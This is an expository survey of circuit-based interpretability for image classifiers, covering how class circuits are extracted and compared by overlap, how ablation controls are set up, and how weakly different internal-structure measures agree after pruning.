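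## Class circuits in vision transformers

Consistency and confusability describe a single late layer, so they can't show whether a network recognised two images of a class in the same way before that point, as the merged class of cats and ships demonstrated. A circuit is a subset of the connections running through the whole network that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, such as recognising corgis. Like the cosine scores of decision patterns, circuits can be compared between two samples of one class to study consistency, or between two classes to study confusability. Researchers can also switch off a circuit and see whether the network changes in the way they expected.

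### Extracting a circuit

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, extracted circuits from two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet's labels and the other a version of OpenCLIP. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and keeps a vector for each. Attention heads move information between patches, and MLP blocks process each patch separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so each component is connected to every later one. The team limited the number of connections by giving the heads in each layer a shared input, which leaves about 2,000 connections in a network with 12 layers of 12 heads.

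To find the circuit for zebras, they start with 128 zebra pictures that the network classifies correctly. Each has a second version, in which software has removed the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background. They run the network on both versions and store what every component adds to the total. Because these contributions simply add up, the team can change what one component sends to another and leave everything else alone. The input to component $v$ becomes

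$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of component $u$ for the original picture, $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its contribution for the picture without the zebra, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if not.

The circuit starts with every connection, and the method tests them one at a time. If swapping in the zebra-free value hardly changes the zebra logit, the method keeps the swap and removes the connection from the circuit. The team then measures how accurate the network is when only the remaining connections carry information about the zebra. They set the cut-offs to keep more than 80% of the original performance. In the network trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections gave near-perfect accuracy on their class.

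This procedure drops connections that carry only background information, because both versions of a picture have the same background and those connections have the same value in each. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it focuses the circuit on the object. But the swapped values still carry the background to the rest of the network. If a network recognised ships partly by the water around them, the circuit would benefit from information about the water without containing the connections that carry it.

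A circuit can also miss small subgroups of images. If one image in twenty depends on different evidence, a sample of 128 contains about six such images. The circuit could fail on all six and still keep far more than 80% of the accuracy.

### Overlap between classes and between repeats

The team measures how similar two circuits are by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either one:

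$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped more with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles and had little overlap with those for animals.

They also extracted 20 circuits for each of ten classes, using a different sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class overlapped by only 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size share between 75% and 89% of their connections.

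The overlap between classes is hard to interpret without this figure. Suppose every circuit has 200 connections, and two circuits for Pembroke corgis share 165 of them. Their overlap is 165/235, or 0.70. If a Pembroke circuit and a Cardigan circuit also had an overlap of 0.70, these overlaps would give no evidence that the network handles the two breeds differently, even though 30% of their combined connections belong to only one circuit. The practical maximum is the overlap between repeats, not 1. Split-half variability served the same purpose for the correlation graphs in the study of neural collapse.

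The lowest overlap to expect is above zero, because even random circuits share some connections. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of the connections overlap by about 0.05 on average, and two that each contain half overlap by 0.33. Circuits should therefore be similar in size when their overlaps are compared. They should also come from samples of the same size, since Żukowska and colleagues found that repeats agreed better as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 images. With these precautions, the overlaps within and between classes are on the same scale, unlike consistency and confusability.

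The researchers attribute the differences between repeats partly to redundancy in the network. If two connections carry much the same evidence, the method can remove either one but not both. Slightly different images can change which one it removes, which affects later choices. The researchers suggest treating the result as a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. However, about a third of the connections formed a stable core, appearing in at least 90% of the circuits for the same class. Related classes had similar cores, which is better evidence of shared processing than the overlap of two individual circuits.

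Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that relatedness had a much smaller effect with another kind of circuit. These circuits consist of activations inside the network, which Zhang calls nodes, rather than connections. The method keeps a small set of the 74,160 nodes and replaces each of the rest with its average over many images. The circuit must reproduce the network's own decision on whether a picture shows the class, both for pictures of that class and for pictures of others. The other classes are needed because a circuit that labels every picture "zebra" would be perfectly accurate on zebra pictures alone.

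Across 100 ImageNet classes, the average overlap was only 0.023 higher for classes in the same group than for classes in different groups. The difference was statistically clear, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.033. It may be so small partly because the groups are broad. "Mammals", for example, includes both the golden retriever and the killer whale, which have much less in common than two breeds of corgi.

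Repeats matter here too, because two identical runs of Zhang's method disagreed on about 3% of the nodes. Since a circuit contains only about 15% of the nodes, the overlap between such runs would be roughly 0.8. This variation is far larger than the effect of relatedness between classes, which is visible only because the 100 classes form 4,950 pairs.

When Zhang trained the circuits on all the images of a class before the others, the circuits of a heavily pruned network were 6.1 percentage points larger than those of the original network. The difference was about 1.5 points when Zhang shuffled the images. Repeating the runs with the images in the same order could not have revealed this bias, because it would have affected every run.

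### Earlier work on class paths

Well before this, researchers had compared classes in convolutional networks by the parts of the network each class uses. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) traced a path for each image, working backwards from the output unit of the predicted class. For each important unit, they kept the smallest set of inputs that supplied a chosen share of its value, such as half. Those inputs became the important units of the layer below, and they repeated the step down to the input image. They then combined the paths of all correctly classified training images in a class to get the class path.

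In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the average Jaccard overlap between two classes was about 0.5. Two paths of equal size with that overlap each share two thirds of their connections with the other. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average overlap of about 0.35, while 5 and 8 had an overlap of 0.6.

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, used paths of this kind to detect images altered to fool a network. The average similarity between class paths was 36.2% for AlexNet on ten random ImageNet classes and 61.2% for ResNet18 on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A ResNet50 on ImageNet gave 37.6%, so AlexNet's older design doesn't explain the gap. Gan and colleagues argue that ten random ImageNet classes usually differ more than the CIFAR-10 classes, which include both cats and dogs. That is plausible, but path size could also matter, because larger paths overlap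 more by chance.

The highest similarity between any two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 0.44, which is surprising because the classes include near-synonyms such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Training may have pushed these classes apart, or the measure may give low values even for two samples of a single class. In the second case, 36% would be close to the highest value we could expect. But Gan and colleagues found that class paths grew little after about 100 images, which suggests that two large samples of a class would produce similar paths. Comparing paths from two halves of each class would settle the question.

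Class paths reflect small subgroups more than class averages do. A unit joins the path if it is necessary for classifying even one image, so a subgroup with 5% of the images adds all its units to the path but barely changes the average. The drawback is that a single mislabelled image also adds all its units if the network has learned its wrong label.

### Switching circuits off

Running a network with only its zebra circuit shows that the circuit is enough to recognise zebras. It doesn't show that the network needs that circuit, since other connections might work equally well. To test whether the circuit is needed, researchers have to interfere with it inside the full network and compare the result with the same interference elsewhere in the network.

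Żukowska and colleagues used a circuit to reduce a known weakness of CLIP models, which can label a picture with a word written on it instead of the object it shows. They extracted a circuit for the effect of the text, using pictures with and without the word. They then estimated the direction in which the text shifts each component's output, and subtracted the part of the output in that direction along the circuit. For large text, the share of pictures that fooled the model fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Subtracting along random sets of connections of the same size had a much weaker effect.

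A second test used the circuits for three weapon classes. The model matched harmless pictures with captions, some of which contained misleading words related to danger. It chose a misleading caption 11.7% of the time. Suppressing a weapon circuit reduced this to about 5%, and suppressing random connections reduced it to about 9%, roughly 40% of the same improvement. Without this control, the entire improvement would have seemed specific to the circuit.

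Zhang used a stricter control, the circuits of other classes. Zhang first pruned a vision transformer by setting 70% of its weights to zero, which sharply lowers accuracy on some classes. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit, which Zhang had extracted before pruning, brought accuracy back to 92%.

Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage, measured by the drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or in random nodes, undid at most 42%. Class circuits therefore contain something specific to their class, even though they overlap.

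Interventions on channels also provide some support for decision patterns. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit, then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Removing the channels most important to a class reduced accuracy on that class more selectively than removing channels chosen by activation. The method uses correct labels only to match groups of channels to classes, not to calculate contributions, so its advantage over activations is harder to attribute to label leakage. It also did better than activations in a vision transformer, but removing channels worked less well there than in convolutional networks.

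### Similarity and actual mistakes

Despite its name, high inter-class confusability does not imply that a network confuses the two classes, only that they look similar inside it. One of the constructed networks classified every image correctly although the activations of its two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.995.

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, tested the expectation on eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They measured the similarity of two classes by the cosine between their output weights, which also help determine the confusability of decision patterns. They linked the most similar classes into trees (graphs without loops), did the same for the classes that each network most often confused, and counted the links that the two sets of trees shared. A single tree of 100 classes has 99 of the 4,950 possible links, so two unrelated trees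 would share only about 2% of their links.

Similarity explained the mistakes better in networks whose most similar classes were also close in WordNet. This trend needs more data, because it is based on only eight networks, and their average closeness in WordNet covered a narrow range. Some pairs of classes were similar for reasons other than meaning. For example, EfficientNetV2 had similar weights for coral reefs and the rock beauty, a reef fish, probably because photographs often show them together.

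For this comparison, Filus and colleagues averaged the two directions of each confusion, such as cats mistaken for dogs and dogs mistaken for cats. But mistakes can go mainly one way. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden-layer features of a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 to predict the network's final answers. The classifier for an early layer often mistook flatfish for men, but not the reverse.

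This happens because many of the flatfish pictures show men holding up their catch, while pictures of men rarely contain a flatfish. As with tuskers and African elephants, a cosine can't express this one-way relation. It could flag the two classes as similar, but a table of mistakes also shows which class has the misleading pictures.

Fröhlich and colleagues also investigated why the network often mistook maples for oaks. Most maples in the dataset had red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks were green. Recolouring one misclassified maple corrected the network's answer, and changing the colour of five oaks made the network less confident that they were oaks. They edited only ten images, but the results suggest that leaf colour contributed to the confusion, which a similarity score can't show.

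The groups of classes the network confused also matched CIFAR-100's 20 official categories only weakly, partly because the official categories separate small, medium-sized and large mammals, a distinction that has little effect on which classes the network confuses. Agreement with a human list of related classes is therefore an imperfect test of any similarity measure, including circuit overlap.

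### Agreement between measures

If all these measures tracked the same underlying property, any one of them could stand in for the rest. Zhang tested whether several of them do by comparing a pruned vision transformer with an unpruned one. Both had received the same additional training, so differences between them should come from pruning.

For each of 100 classes, Zhang calculated how much pruning had changed:

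- the size of the class circuit, counted in nodes and in weights
- how well individual neurons pick out the class, and how many classes they respond to
- the same two properties for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler parts
- how well attribution maps, which highlight important pixels, identify the pixels that affect the answer

These measures mostly didn't change together, although several should have if pruning had simplified how the network recognises a particular class. Of the 24 pairs of measures, 15 were weakly related, meaning that the whole 95% interval for their rank correlation lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The other nine were either too uncertain to classify this way or slightly more strongly related. The highest correlation was 0.27, between changes in neurons and in attribution maps. No correlation involving circuits was stronger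 than 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in ranks.

Noise probably does not explain the weak correlations between circuits and attribution maps. The changes in attribution maps were fairly consistent between two halves of each class's images, and the changes in circuit size were consistent between repeated extractions, although Zhang repeated these for only six classes. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the strongest correlation only from 0.15 to 0.18.

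The result concerns changes between two networks, and measures can agree more closely within a single network. In the original network, for example, the size of a class's circuit had an absolute correlation of about 0.7 with the network's average confidence in that class. Zhang's measures didn't include consistency or confusability, so how those two relate to circuits is still unknown.

Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a single score as a measure of "internal structure". Pruning doubled one measure of how cleanly the weights divide into modules, from 0.27 to 0.54, but the average class circuit grew slightly, from 15.0% to 15.8% of the nodes. Someone who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the network had become simpler. Similarly, a rise in consistency means that the last-layer patterns of a class have become more alike. Finding out whether the class's circuit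 has become smaller or more distinct requires a separate measurement.
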